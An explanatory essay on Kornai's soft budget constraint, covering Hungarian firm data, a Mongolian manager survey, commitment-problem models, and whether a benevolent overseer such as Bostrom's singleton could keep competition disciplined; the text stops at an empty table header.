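# Soft budget constraints and competition under a benevolent overseer

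## Budget constraints, rescue and competition under an overseer

On 1 January 1968 the communist government of Hungary introduced the New Economic Mechanism, a reform of its planned economy. Until then ministries had run the country's state-owned firms through compulsory production targets. The reform abolished these targets and made profit the measure of a firm's success. Managers could now decide what to make and how much, look for their own customers and suppliers, and invest profits. Firms made 49.5 per cent of the country's investment decisions, by value, in 1968 and 53.1 per cent in 1974. Buyers gained the right to choose between domestic goods and imports. The state still fixed some prices, limited others and left the rest free.

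Suppose the ministry in that economy has told the director of a furniture factory to earn a profit, and the factory competes with others for customers. Costs overrun, the tables do not sell, and the factory ends the year with a loss. In a market economy, a factory that goes on like this runs out of money and closes. In Hungary, the state taxed away much of what firms earned, but a firm with too little left to pay necessary wage rises or repay its loans could regularly get a tax reduction or a subsidy from the centre, so the factory stayed open. The Hungarian economist János Kornai made this pattern famous. Kornai (2012) later wrote, in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say*, that loss-making state firms did not fear financial collapse because they could count on the bodies above them to bail them out.

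Rescue was only one cause of weak competition in Hungary. Mergers had combined many firms into very large ones, and the government never freed import trade in practice, so a factory often had few rivals. But even where rivals existed, losing to them did not put a firm out of business, a separate problem that more rivals would not have solved.

### The basic terms

An organisation's *budget constraint* is the requirement that it cover its spending from its own revenue and initial funds. The constraint is *hard* if it holds, so that persistent losses force the organisation to shrink or close. It is *soft* if the organisation expects outside help when it runs a loss.

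Vahabi (2025), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, explains that Kornai took the budget constraint to be an empirical fact about how people behave under particular institutions, so it may hold in one country and fail in another. Textbook economics instead treats the constraint as part of the logic of planning, since any rational plan must take limited means into account. The American economist Robert Clower held a similar view. The constraint can also hold only in part. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, tied the degree of softness to a subjective probability: the more likely an organisation thinks it is that someone else will pay for its excess spending, the softer its constraint.

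A *rescue* is any help that keeps a failing competitor going. Subsidy is the obvious form, and for a long time researchers studied little else. Kornai's *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish version of an essay from 2014, lists many more. A rescuer can write off or reschedule an organisation's debt, exempt it from a tax, rewrite the tax law in its favour, lend to it when no careful bank would, or, where the state controls prices, raise the price of what it sells. Protection from rivals belongs on the list too. Several of these measures never appear in a public budget as spending on a failed firm.

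The *overseer* is the authority that sets the rules of a competition and can rescue those who lose it. The *competitors* are the organisations or agents taking part, and *managed competition* is competition that an overseer sets up and supervises. In Hungary the state was the overseer and the firms were the competitors. The two are unequal by definition. Kornai describes their relation as vertical, with a weaker party that asks and a stronger one that grants, so he regards it as one of domination and subordination more than an economic one. Instead of rescuing a failing competitor, the overseer can choose *liquidation*, which means closing it and putting its buildings, machines and people to other uses.

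A rescue can look foolish *ex ante*, before anyone has spent the money or chosen how hard to work, but sensible *ex post*, after the loss has occurred. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, describes this for a lender and a borrower. Ex ante, the lender wants to be tough, because a borrower who fears failure will try harder to avoid it. Ex post, once the borrower has failed, the lender has reason to restructure the debt and perhaps to lend more. The borrower can foresee this, so the lender's tough stance is not credible and does little to encourage effort. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of keeping a threat or promise that one will later have reason to break, and have built formal models of it. The problem can arise without anyone being weak or corrupt, because a lender who acts reasonably at each step can still end up with a careless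 borrower.

### One bailout, and insurance

*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai 2014) argues that a budget constraint becomes soft only when rescue comes to be expected. A single bailout does not make it soft, so Kornai rejects the common use of the term as another name for a bailout. Suppose the director of the furniture factory has always expected it to close if it fails, and after one disastrous year the ministry surprises everybody by paying its debts. She had already chosen her suppliers, staffing and investments believing that a loss would close the factory, so the bailout could not affect those choices.

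A rescue can still affect the director's next choices, though, and those of every other director who hears of it. Kornai traces the expectation of rescue to precedent, especially the frequent rescue of other organisations in similar trouble. But a firm's budget constraint can be soft even if the firm has never been rescued. Its managers may count on help and spend recklessly for years, yet never need it because of luck or a good market. A list of past bailouts is therefore an imperfect guide to how soft budgets are now.

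Insurance, like a rescue, pays out after a loss, and the insured expects the payment, but the insured has paid for it. A factory that insures itself against fire pays the premium out of its own revenue, in return for a claim whose terms both sides settled beforehand. When the warehouse burns down, the factory draws on the claim it bought, so its spending still comes from its own means. Insurance can also make people careless, but an insurer that has to stay in business charges higher premiums for bad risks, leaves part of each loss with the customer, and does not insure a factory against failing to sell its tables.

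Kornai once compared the state's treatment of firms under socialism before reform to an insurance contract. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how state support differed from commercial insurance. The state covered losses in full and unconditionally, and it guaranteed the survival even of firms that lost money year after year. No commercial insurer could offer those terms. A competitor that pays the full expected cost of its own insurance still has a hard budget constraint. If the overseer charges less than that cost, or pays out more than the terms allow, the shortfall is in effect a rescue.

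### How Kornai came to the idea

Skidelsky (2007), in *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, places Kornai in the line of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich von Hayek, who had argued in the 1930s that central planning could not be efficient. Skidelsky notes that Kornai was the first of these critics to write from experience of an existing planned economy, and that he had a different objection. Hayek had argued that no central authority could gather all the knowledge it would need. Kornai thought the problem was incentives, and that managers would have little reason to keep costs down even under a planner with perfect information.

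Kornai first presented the idea of the soft budget constraint in lectures at Stockholm University in 1976. He included it in his 1978 presidential address to the Econometric Society, published in *Econometrica* in 1979, and gave it a full chapter in his 1980 book *Economics of Shortage*. A 1983 article tested it on data from firms. The 1986 article extended the argument to Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, the socialist countries that had gone furthest in introducing markets. Reformers there had given firms a profit motive and some freedom to act on it, but Kornai still found soft budget constraints, which made firms respond weakly to prices and reduced efficiency. He later added that the softer the constraint, the more managers shift their attention from production and markets to cultivating the officials who will decide on help.

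*Economics of Shortage* attributed all this to a single cause, paternalism. The state had created its firms and looked on them as its children, so it had to make sure that they survived. Kornai emphasized paternalism partly because of censorship. The communist party still ruled Hungary in 1980, and he wanted the book to appear there legally, so he left out the party's monopoly of power and hinted at it with the phrase "institutional attributes". Most Western readers missed the hint and concluded that he considered paternalism the root cause, a misreading that still saddened him three decades later. In *The Socialist System*, published in 1992, he could state his view openly. He described a causal chain of five links, with the party's undivided power and official ideology in the first and paternalism and the soft budget constraint only in the fourth.

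Others go further and deny that paternalism was the main cause. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* (2021) finds stronger reasons in the method of material balances, by which Soviet-type planners matched the supply of each good to its planned uses. Such a system, it argues, cannot let a firm close merely because it loses money. If the only ball-bearing plant closes, every factory whose plan assumes ball bearings will run short. This seems plausible for the classical Soviet economy. It explains less about Hungary after 1968, where rescues continued without compulsory targets, and it cannot explain the cases that researchers later found under capitalism, among which Kornai mentions Italian hospitals, Japanese banks and the handling of Greek government debt. He came to regard the soft budget constraint as a family of related conditions, like cancers, with more than one cause. He still counted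 paternalism among the causes, along with the jobs that a closure destroys, the damage to suppliers and customers, and the discontent that follows.

### A singleton, and competition inside it

As an overseer, Hungary's government was limited by its border, the foreign markets beyond it and a larger power to the east. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an overseer without such limits in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, as would a friendly superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human being) if it were so powerful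 that no one could thwart its plans. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within reach of it. Bostrom allows that a singleton might contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a superintelligent one might do little more than enforce certain background conditions, almost unnoticed by the inhabitants.

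Some people want a singleton because it could stop races that no participant can quit alone. Bostrom's examples are arms races with ever more destructive weapons, a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources at stake, and evolutionary competition that drives a population towards a dreadful end. Yet the same people have three reasons to keep some competition going inside the singleton. First, people who can lose their position have a motive to work well, which is Kornai's concern. Second, rival attempts can reveal the best method where nobody knows it in advance, a point that follows from Hayek's concern. Third, competition can replace what works badly. Bostrom argues that in a divided world, a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its rivals, lose part of its population to emigration, and copy or give way to societies that do better. A bad singleton would lack this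 correction, and he suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger.

Rescuing losers would weaken some of these reasons more than others. Discovery requires the overseer to observe which attempt worked, so it might survive even if the overseer is quite generous to those whose attempts failed. Replacement requires failed arrangements to give up their resources. Effort requires competitors to believe beforehand that they will lose something if they fail, so the expectation of rescue weakens it most. This ranking is an inference from Kornai's economics; Bostrom's note does not discuss what should happen to the losers.

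The central question, when the two writers are read together, is whether an authority that cares about every loser and could rescue any of them can make losing have consequences. The Hungarian state had power over its firms and, on Kornai's account, something like a parent's attachment to them. A benevolent singleton would have more of both. Compassion can soften a budget constraint even without a ruling party. When Kornai wrote about households that could not repay their loans, he granted that "the hearts of all good-natured people" go out to the dispossessed. He then asked who had gained from Hungary's mass rescues of debtors in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that some were investors who had borrowed to buy homes to rent out, and he thought the rescue encouraged them to try again.

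Financial limits may not impose the missing discipline either. Guriev points out that in a market economy, failed rescues bankrupt either the borrower or the lender. In the Soviet economy the state owned both, so it accumulated the losses, and its deficit rose from nothing to 30 per cent of national output in its last years. By inference, a singleton would be in the same position, with no solvent outsider to take over when its resources ran short. If it were rich enough, it might continue its rescues for a very long time.

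To judge whether such a competition disciplines anyone, an observer has to answer four questions. The first is whether the competitors expect rescue, which the overseer's announcements may not reveal. The second is whether the overseer will in fact rescue a competitor that fails, which depends on what the overseer gains and loses, ex post, by letting the failure stand. The third is how much incentive remains if rescue does come. A rescued competitor may still lose rank, income or independence, and the prospect of those losses can sustain some rivalry. The fourth is whether the overseer can make a refusal believable before the loss occurs, when belief can still change what the competitors do.

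## Finding out whether competitors expect to be rescued

A firm's accounts record the help it has received, not the help its managers expect, so economists have to infer softness from indirect signs. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003), a review of the research, classifies the causes and consequences of softness, and observers can look for signs of both. Money can reach a failing firm through subsidies, tax arrears, bad loans and overdue trade credit. The long survival of chronic loss-makers and the rarity of closures show what happens to firms that fail. Researchers can also survey managers about whether they expect help.

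### Signs in the accounts

Subsidies are the easiest sign to count, but a government may pay them for reasons that have nothing to do with failure. When a city pays a bus company to run a night service that fares would not cover, it is buying a service, and the company can still go broke if it runs the buses badly. A firm that receives no subsidy may also still expect one. Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, give both reasons for treating current subsidies as a very imperfect measure of softness.

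Tax arrears are taxes that a firm owes but has not paid. If the tax office does nothing about them, the firm has in effect received a loan that no official had to approve. Many firms occasionally pay late, so the sign to look for is a debt that grows year after year while the firm goes on trading.

Bad loans turn up in sound banking systems too, because lenders make mistakes. Kornai and the economist Ágnes Matits, writing in *Acta Oeconomica* (1984), suggested looking at how a bank picks its borrowers and how it treats them afterwards, since the interest rate doesn't show either. A bank softens budget constraints if it prefers firms in trouble to firms with good prospects, or if it lets borrowers miss their payments.

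With trade credit, a supplier might deliver timber in March and the furniture factory pay for it in May. If the factory still hasn't paid by December and the supplier keeps delivering, the supplier is financing the factory's losses. The courts may be too slow to enforce the debt, or the supplier may expect the state to settle everybody's debts eventually. In the second case, the supplier probably has a soft budget constraint too.

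Help can move from one of these channels to another, so an observer who watches only one can misjudge whether the constraint has hardened. Suppose the furniture factory loses 10 million forints a year and the ministry covers the loss with a subsidy. The government then abolishes such subsidies and announces that firms must live on their own revenue. The factory stops paying 10 million forints a year in tax, and the tax office lets the debt grow. The director has as much money as before, but an observer tracking only subsidies sees them fall to zero and concludes that the constraint has hardened. The director has also learned that even a public ban on subsidies did not end the help, so she may well expect rescue more strongly than she did before the ban.

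Adding up the aid from every channel avoids this mistake, as long as the observer can find them all. Anderson and his co-authors doubted that anyone could in the countries then leaving central planning, where state aid took many forms and much of it was hard to uncover.

### Profits before and after the state's intervention in Hungary

Kornai and Matits measured the combined effect of taxes and subsidies on profits, rather than judging each form of aid separately. They used the balance sheets of all Hungary's state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980, 1,636 of them in the final year. For each firm they calculated an "original profit", the profit it would have shown without that year's taxes and subsidies, by taking the profit in its official accounts, adding back the taxes, and subtracting the subsidies and exemptions. They then compared this figure with the firm's profit after taxes and subsidies.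 Finance ministry officials had counted 228 separate measures that affected profits, and the calculation captured their joint effect.

In 1980, subsidies to Hungarian firms came to 1.09 times their original profit, and taxes came to 1.28 times. Heavy taxation alone does not soften a budget constraint, though. If the state took half of every firm's profit under fixed rules, the firm that earned the most would still keep the most. The correlation coefficient between profits before and after tax would be 1, which means that the two rise together in a straight line. A coefficient of 0 means that they have no such relation. For Hungarian firms, the coefficient between original profitability (profit divided by the firm's assets) and profitability after redistribution was 0.23 in 1978 and 0.22 in each of the next two years. In industry it fell from 0.12 to 0.07 and then to practically zero.

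The change came mostly at the two ends of the scale, as the figures for 1980 show.

| State-owned firms in 1980 | Before taxes and subsidies | In the official accounts | After all redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share making a loss | 24.02% | 2.32% | 0.18% |
| Number earning over 30% on assets | 168 | 68 | 8 |

Roughly 390 firms made a loss before the state stepped in, and about three made one afterwards. The state treated firms with larger original losses more favourably. The same process took most of the gains away from the firms that had done best. The researchers count this as softening too, since a director who will lose an exceptional profit has little reason to pursue one. They also looked for signs that the state favoured large firms, priority industries or directors with good connections, but the results were inconclusive, and profitability was the only criterion they could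 confirm.

The levelling also affected workers. The 1968 reform had introduced a profit share, an addition to wages meant to give the whole workforce an interest in the firm's results. But in most sectors and years the authors found no relation between the profit share and profits, and in some sectors loss-making firms paid it too.

Their evidence on survival is more direct. More than 20 per cent of the firms permanently made an original loss. Yet for every 100 firms operating throughout the five years, only 6.5 disappeared through liquidation or merger, and most of these had not been failing. In light industry, the firms about to disappear after 1978 had earned 21.47 per cent on their assets before redistribution, while the long-term survivors had earned 8.76 per cent. Most other branches showed the same pattern. Officials ended these firms by administrative decision, for reasons other than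 losses. A simple count of closures would therefore have misled an observer into thinking that losses put Hungarian firms out of business.

A firm's original profitability had no positive relation to its investment in later years, with every coefficient between −0.11 and −0.01. In Kornai and Matits's figures, profitability after redistribution in 1977 had a correlation of 0.30 with investment in 1978, which is too high to be chance among so many firms. This makes their conclusion that investment did not depend on profitability after redistribution doubtful. A firm's growth seems to have depended somewhat on the profit the state left it, but not on the profit it originally earned.

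Kornai and Matits acknowledged a weakness in the Hungarian figures. The state set or limited many prices, so original profit is a poor guide to how well a firm was run. If the state orders a bakery to sell bread below cost and pays it the difference, the bakery will show an original loss and a large subsidy however efficient it is. If the payment is a fixed amount per loaf, the bakery's budget constraint could even stay hard, because a wasteful bakery would still run out of money. Some of the levelling must be of this kind, and we cannot separate it from rescue using the profit figures. Kornai and Matits replied that they were concerned with the combined effect of all the measures, whatever the justification for each. They thought that moderate redistribution under clear and stable rules might leave constraints hard, but that Hungary had gone far beyond this, with hundreds of taxes and subsidies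 whose rules kept changing under lobbying. The survival figures support them, because price controls do not explain why firms with persistent losses so seldom closed.

Two comparisons within the data also help. The first is between state farms and factories. On state farms, the correlation between original profitability and profitability after redistribution was still 0.86 in 1979 and 0.73 in 1980. The same government oversaw both farms and factories, so softness was not uniform even under one overseer. The paper suggests that state farms, and the officials dealing with them, partly adapted to the cooperatives and private plots that dominated Hungarian agriculture and worked for profit. The second comparison is over time. In the late 1970s the government repeatedly declared that it would make financial conditions harder for firms, and took several measures to do so, but the 1980 figures show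 no break with earlier years. An observer who relied on the declarations would have wrongly concluded that budget constraints had hardened.

### Asking managers in Mongolia

All this evidence concerns what the state did. It seems safe to infer that directors who watched it for years came to expect it, but nobody had asked them. In mid-1996, Anderson, Korsun and Murrell asked directors in Mongolia what they expected. The country had left communism in 1990 and then privatised 483 large enterprises by giving every citizen vouchers to exchange for shares. The survey covered 249 of these enterprises, including 109 that the state still partly owned. More than 99 per cent of those approached took part.

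Each manager had to imagine that bad market conditions had caused a sudden drop in revenue, so the enterprise might have to lay off workers. The manager then rated the help they would expect from national or local government on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 meant none, 5 meant half the lost revenue, and 10 meant all of it. The researchers attributed the drop to the market because they assumed that managers would not answer honestly if the question suggested that the managers were to blame. They mentioned jobs because almost everyone in Mongolia thought protecting jobs was good, so a manager could admit to expecting that kind of help without embarrassment.

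Of all the managers, 73.1 per cent answered 0 and 26.9 per cent expected at least some help. The answers depended heavily on who owned the enterprise. The proportion expecting help was 19.3 per cent where the state held no shares, 27.6 per cent where a local government held shares, and 47.1 per cent where the central government did. On average, managers of enterprises with central government ownership expected the state to replace about 24 per cent of the lost revenue, compared with 7.5 per cent for those with no state ownership.

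These differences might have had some other source, so Anderson and colleagues added further characteristics of the enterprises to the analysis, one at a time and then together. Central ownership remained by far the strongest predictor. In their basic estimate, an extra 52 percentage points of central ownership was enough to move an enterprise from the border between answers 0 and 1 to an answer between 5 and 6. Even complete local ownership would not have moved it that far. The number of employees made no clear difference, but enterprises whose products and regions were associated with a large share of the national market tended to expect more help. Current profits did not predict the answers, so a search for soft budget constraints that looked only at loss-makers would have missed healthy enterprises whose managers were counting on the state.

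A more serious difficulty is that the state might have kept shares in the enterprises that any government would have rescued. If so, ownership would accompany soft budgets without causing them. When the researchers used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of ownership from unobserved traits of the enterprises the state had kept, the effect of central ownership was stronger. The history also weakens this objection, because a reforming government had settled the terms of privatisation for two-thirds of the enterprises before the middle of 1992, while the managers in 1996 were predicting the behaviour of its more conservative successor.

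Mongolia's local governments could not borrow, and they had to compete with one another for workers and investors. The central government could borrow, and foreign donors gave it more in times of crisis. By inference, a singleton would be much more like the central government than the local ones, since no outside lender could refuse it and its people could not leave for a neighbouring government.

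The survey has limits. Managers answered about bad luck, so their answers do not show whether they expected rescue from their own mistakes. Only that expectation would give them a reason to be careless. An anonymous referee suggested that the results might instead reflect a sensible owner who cannot tell why an enterprise is in trouble and helps a viable one through hard times. The authors accepted that their findings were consistent with this, but thought that a policy of protecting jobs fitted Mongolian politics better. The scale is also ambiguous, because the question began with how likely help was, but the numbers stood for how much of the loss the government would cover. A manager who saw an even chance of full rescue and one who was certain that the government would cover half the loss might both have answered 5.

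### Whether soft budgets change what firms do

A manager who expects to be rescued may still keep costs down out of pride or habit, or because they want a better job. Finding out whether soft budget constraints affect competition therefore requires evidence of how managers behave.

*Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint* (Li and Liang, 1998) examined Chinese state enterprises that were losing money during the country's market reforms. The losses came partly from employing people who did not work in production, investing in projects with below-average returns, and paying excessive bonuses. A firm that had to live on its own revenue would have good reason to avoid all three. But Li and Liang tested theories of the soft budget constraint by looking for the conduct each one predicts, so their results show that the conduct occurred and was costly, but don't measure how much of it was caused by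 the expectation of rescue.

Dong and Putterman (2001), in *On the Emergence of Labour Redundancy in China's State Industry*, measured surplus labour directly in 752 state firms from 1980 to 1994. They estimated how much output one more worker added and compared it with the worker's full cost, including bonuses, subsidies and benefits in kind. If another worker adds goods worth 60 yuan and costs the firm 100, the firm has too many workers. By this test, redundancy rose over the period, though industries differed a great deal. China was opening its economy to markets in these years, so market reform alone did not make state firms shed their surplus workers.

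Surplus labour can also have another cause. Anderson and his co-authors describe an argument, made about China, that the state had burdened its older firms with welfare duties towards their workers and covered their losses in return. On this account, the surplus workers are partly the reason for the rescue, and a manager who keeps them on is following instructions. The firm's budget constraint is soft either way, but cutting off the money without lifting the duties would bankrupt the firm before its manager could cut costs.

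Coricelli and Djankov's *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring* studied more than 4,000 Romanian enterprises from 1992 to 1995 and found that harder budget constraints led them to shed labour. Its theoretical model predicts this response, since a firm under pressure can cut costs with the means it has. The model also predicts that a firm will merely shrink if no lender will finance new products and equipment. A hard budget constraint may therefore not be enough to get competitors to try out better methods.

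Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, surveyed research on the 27 countries that were leaving central planning, where more than 150,000 large enterprises had to adapt. They report that some enterprises broke into world markets and came to look just like their Western competitors, while many others failed slowly, sometimes kept going by barter and subsidies. We would expect such slow failures where budget constraints are soft, but they do not show that the subsidies kept those enterprises from adapting, since enterprises that could not adapt were also the most likely to need subsidies.

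A soft budget constraint can weaken a competitor's response to opportunities as well as to threats. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan studied California hospitals after the state began to pay extra to those that treated many poor patients. Private hospitals, both for-profit and nonprofit, took in more of the poor patients who had become profitable. Public hospitals hardly responded, because the local governments that owned them reduced their own support when the hospitals' revenue rose. The two kinds of private hospital behaved alike, which suggests that a hospital's budget constraint mattered more than its declared purpose. Kornai and Matits had described the same mechanism among Hungary's most profitable firms, in which a competitor has little reason to care about gains or losses because its overseer absorbs them all. However, Duggan found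 no sign that the extra spending had improved the health of the poor.

### When the stronger firms are the ones left to stand alone

Most of this research compares firms that have hard budget constraints with firms that have soft ones, but the two groups often differed to begin with, which makes the comparison unreliable. Suppose an overseer supports ten firms and decides to save money. It will probably withdraw support first from the five that can manage without it, since few people will complain. A year later, those five have lower costs and better products than the five it still supports, but they also did before they lost support. An analyst who sees only the later figures will conclude that the hard constraint made these firms stronger, when the overseerHad imposed it on them because they were already strong.

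The bias can also run the other way. If an overseer gives up on its weakest firms and keeps helping those it thinks can recover, hard constraints will appear to be associated with poor performance. Guriev describes another source of bias in a theoretical model where state firms compete with private ones. State firms that count on rescue can afford to pay more for labour and capital. Private firms that fail close and drop out of the statistics, while failing state firms remain. In the model, the surviving state firms are larger and more profitable than the surviving private firms, even though the average private firm is better run. Researchers who compare only the survivors would conclude that soft constraints do no harm.

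A good study therefore counts the firms that closed along with those that remain, and follows the same firms before and after their constraint changed. The change should also have an outside cause, unrelated to how each firm was doing. California's new payments come close, because they altered the rewards for many hospitals at once. But hospital ownership was not random, so public hospitals may have differed from private ones in other ways that affected their response.

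### A checklist for ten nurseries

Suppose a city oversees ten independent nurseries that compete for children. Three years ago it announced that it would no longer cover their losses. Here is one way an observer could check whether the nurseries believe this. All the figures are invented.

1. *Add up every kind of help.* Yearly subsidies have fallen from 6 million euros to 1 million. But the nurseries rent their buildings from the city, and since the announcement their unpaid rent has grown by 4.5 million a year. Total help has gone from 6 million to 5.5 million.

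2. *Compare results before and after help.* Without subsidies and unpaid rent, three nurseries would have made a loss in each of the last five years. With them, all ten break even or better.

3. *Find out why anyone closed.* There used to be an eleventh nursery, and it closed last year. It was making a profit, and the city wanted the building for a school. Its closure gives the others no reason to fear a loss.

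4. *Ask the managers in private.* Ask what share of a shortfall the city would cover if births in the district fell, and then ask the same about a shortfall caused by overspending. Give likelihood and amount separate questions. Four managers think it likely that the city would pay at least half in both cases. Three of them run the loss-making nurseries. The fourth runs the largest nursery, which makes a profit and has never received a subsidy, so the accounts would not have given it away.

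5. *Look for a change in conduct.* Since the announcement, the other six nurseries have cut their food and energy costs, and these four have not. That fits the managers' answers. But the six include most of the healthy nurseries, and they may simply have better managers.

6. *Look for a change that came from outside.* Last year a revision of the city boundary moved one of the three loss-making nurseries into a neighbouring town, which has let nurseries close before. If its manager now expects no help and starts to cut costs, while the two loss-makers still in the city carry on as before, the expectation of rescue was probably holding those cuts back. With a single nursery the observer should also check whether anything else changed in the move, such as the rent or the number of children nearby.

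## Working out whether the overseer will rescue

A manager who expects rescue is predicting what the overseer will do after a loss. She can base that prediction on precedent or on what the overseer will prefer once the money has been lost. Economists have worked out several versions of this commitment problem, and the two earliest were not about socialist firms.

### The Samaritan and the flood plain

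The economist James M. Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025) adapts the biblical story of a traveller who stops to help a stranger. In Buchanan's version, the stranger can choose whether to work. The Samaritan would most like to help him when he works, but she would rather help him when he is idle than leave him hungry. He would most like to get her help without working. Once he understands this, he stops working, and she still helps him. She could have threatened at the start to help only if he worked, but once he is hungry in front of her, she no longer wants to carry out the threat.

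Buchanan called this the active form of the dilemma, because the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the other person does. In the passive form, she wants to help only if the other person does not work. Soft budget constraints mostly resemble the passive form. A ministry does not want to subsidise a factory that covers its costs, so the director gets the ministry's money only by making a loss.

Buchanan attributed the difficulty to compassion. Economists often use his phrase, "the Samaritan's dilemma", simply for aid that fails to improve the recipients' position. An essay in ProMarket points out that he was also writing about the helper, who needs "strategic courage", the willingness to refuse help now to improve how people behave later. A Samaritan who is more troubled by the stranger's hunger needs more of this courage.

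*Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, a formal analysis of the same game, concludes that there is no dilemma. It finds that Buchanan's outcome appears as soon as the Samaritan's altruism reaches a certain threshold, but that both players are satisfied with it. The outcome is also Pareto-efficient, which means that no change could make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The conclusion may be right when only two people are involved and the Samaritan uses his own resources. But an overseer usually uses resources that other people could have used, and those people may be less satisfied with the outcome.

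The problem does not depend on compassion either. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can defeat its own purposes just by choosing the best available policy at each moment. In their best-known example, a government does not want houses on a flood plain, so it says that it will never build flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that defences will be worth their cost once several hundred families live on the plain, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the defences.

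Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Today's best plan is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened and the government's aims are the same. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel award, on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, describes the problem as affecting many policy decisions, including tax rates and monetary policy. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the flood example with relief payments instead of defences, and gives "no flood relief, period" as the simplest rule a government could adopt. Such a rule keeps people off the plain only if they believe the government will still follow it when their homes flood.

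### A manager who leaves the work undone

Mark Schaffer applied this reasoning to socialist firms in 1989. In his model, a manager decides how hard to work, and the centre (his term for the authority above the firm) then decides whether to put in more resources. If the manager shirks, the firm's output will be lost unless the centre puts in more.

Invented figures illustrate the problem. A factory's annual output is worth 10, and avoiding the effort of careful work is worth 2 to the manager. If she neglects the work, the centre can still save the output by spending 4 on overtime and replacement materials. When the deadline approaches and the work is not done, the centre spends the 4 because it would otherwise lose 10. The manager knows this in advance, so she neglects the work, and the centre spends 4 to save output that she could have secured with effort worth 2.

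If the centre could make the manager believe that it would let the output go, and she stood to lose her post as well, she would do the work and the centre would never need to carry out the threat. But carrying it out would leave the centre 6 worse off, and the manager can calculate this as well as the centre can. The waste comes entirely from what she knows about the centre, not from any fault in her or the factory.

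### A poor project that nobody can recognise at the start

In Schaffer's model the manager chooses her effort. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, studied managers who, unlike the funder, know how good their projects are. The bank in their original model wants only profit.

1. A manager asks the bank for one unit of capital. She knows whether her project is good or poor. The bank knows only what proportion of all projects are good, so it has to treat every applicant alike.
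2. A good project takes one period, and earns more than it cost.
3. A poor project takes two periods. At the end of the first it has earned nothing, and the bank now knows that it is poor, but the first unit of capital is gone.
4. The bank can stop and lose everything it lent. Or it can lend a second unit, supervise the project, and collect an uncertain return at the end. It lends again if the expected return, after the cost of supervision, is more than 1.
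5. The manager foresees all this before she applies. The bank takes the whole of the visible return, but she keeps a *private benefit*, such as perks, experience, a better reputation or money that she manages to divert. A finished project gives her a gain and an abandoned one a loss. If she expects the second loan, she applies.

Suppose a poor project will return 1.4 after supervision. At step 4 the bank gains 0.4 by lending the second unit. Over both periods it loses 0.6, and it would have turned the project down at step 1 if it could have recognised it as poor. The bank lends again even though it doesn't care about the manager or her workers. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore describe softness as the "normal" state of affairs, and think the puzzle is how a budget constraint can ever be hard. Their answer is to divide credit among several lenders.

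Dewatripont and Maskin argue that a bank's threat to imprison managers who bring it poor projects would not be very credible, because the bank may need those same managers to finish the work. The bank might instead try to buy them off by paying a small fee to anyone who returns the capital unspent. Managers of good projects would refuse, since they have more to gain by going ahead. But the offer would also reward managers with hopeless projects, whom the bank would otherwise usually catch before spending anything.

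Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, admits a larger gap in the models, which assume without explanation that a bank cannot gain a reputation for toughness. Such a reputation might keep poor projects away. The models therefore show what follows if an overseer cannot commit itself, without establishing that every overseer is in that position.

### The same project under an overseer that counts everyone

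Kornai, Maskin and Roland gave a version in which the funder cares about welfare as well as money. Starting a project costs 1, and refinancing a poor one costs 1 more. Rescue brings the project's financial return, the manager's private benefit, and an *external effect*, which is what the project's survival does for everyone else, such as workers and suppliers, compared with closure. Closing the project brings the resale value of its assets and whatever the manager gains or loses from closure. The overseer rescues if

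return + private benefit + external effect − 1 > resale value + manager's benefit on closure.

This comparison leaves out the first unit because the overseer has already spent it. That unit does matter when judging whether the project should have started. A poor project uses two units in total, so starting it was a mistake if the return, the private benefit and the external effect add up to less than 2.

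In this example with invented values, the ministry funds new workshops at its furniture factories, and one workshop is poor. If the ministry pays for a second year, the workshop will return 0.9, its manager will gain 0.3, and workers and suppliers will gain 0.4. If the ministry closes it, the machines will sell for 0.2, and the manager will lose 0.2 from damage to her career.

| | Caring overseer rescues | Caring overseer closes | Money lender rescues | Money lender closes |
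|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return or resale value | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Manager | 0.3 | −0.2 | not counted | not counted |
| Everyone else | 0.4 | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| Second unit of capital | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The caring overseer rescues the workshop because rescue yields 0.6 and closure yields 0, whereas a lender that counts only money closes it because closure yields 0.2 and rescue yields −0.1. The workshop's total benefits are 1.6 and its total costs are 2, so it loses 0.4 even by the caring overseer's reckoning. The overseer should therefore never have funded it in the first year, even though rescuing it in the second is right.

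The manager of a poor project does not need to be sure of rescue to apply. If she puts the chance at *q*, her expected gain is 0.3*q* − 0.2(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 0.4. An overseer could therefore refuse more than half the time and still deter nobody. This fits Kornai's view that softness is a matter of subjective probability.

To work out the cost of a rescue policy, suppose that 60 per cent of potential projects are good and that each good project yields 0.8 after all costs.

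| What managers expect | What the overseer does with poor projects | Welfare per potential project |
|---|---|---|
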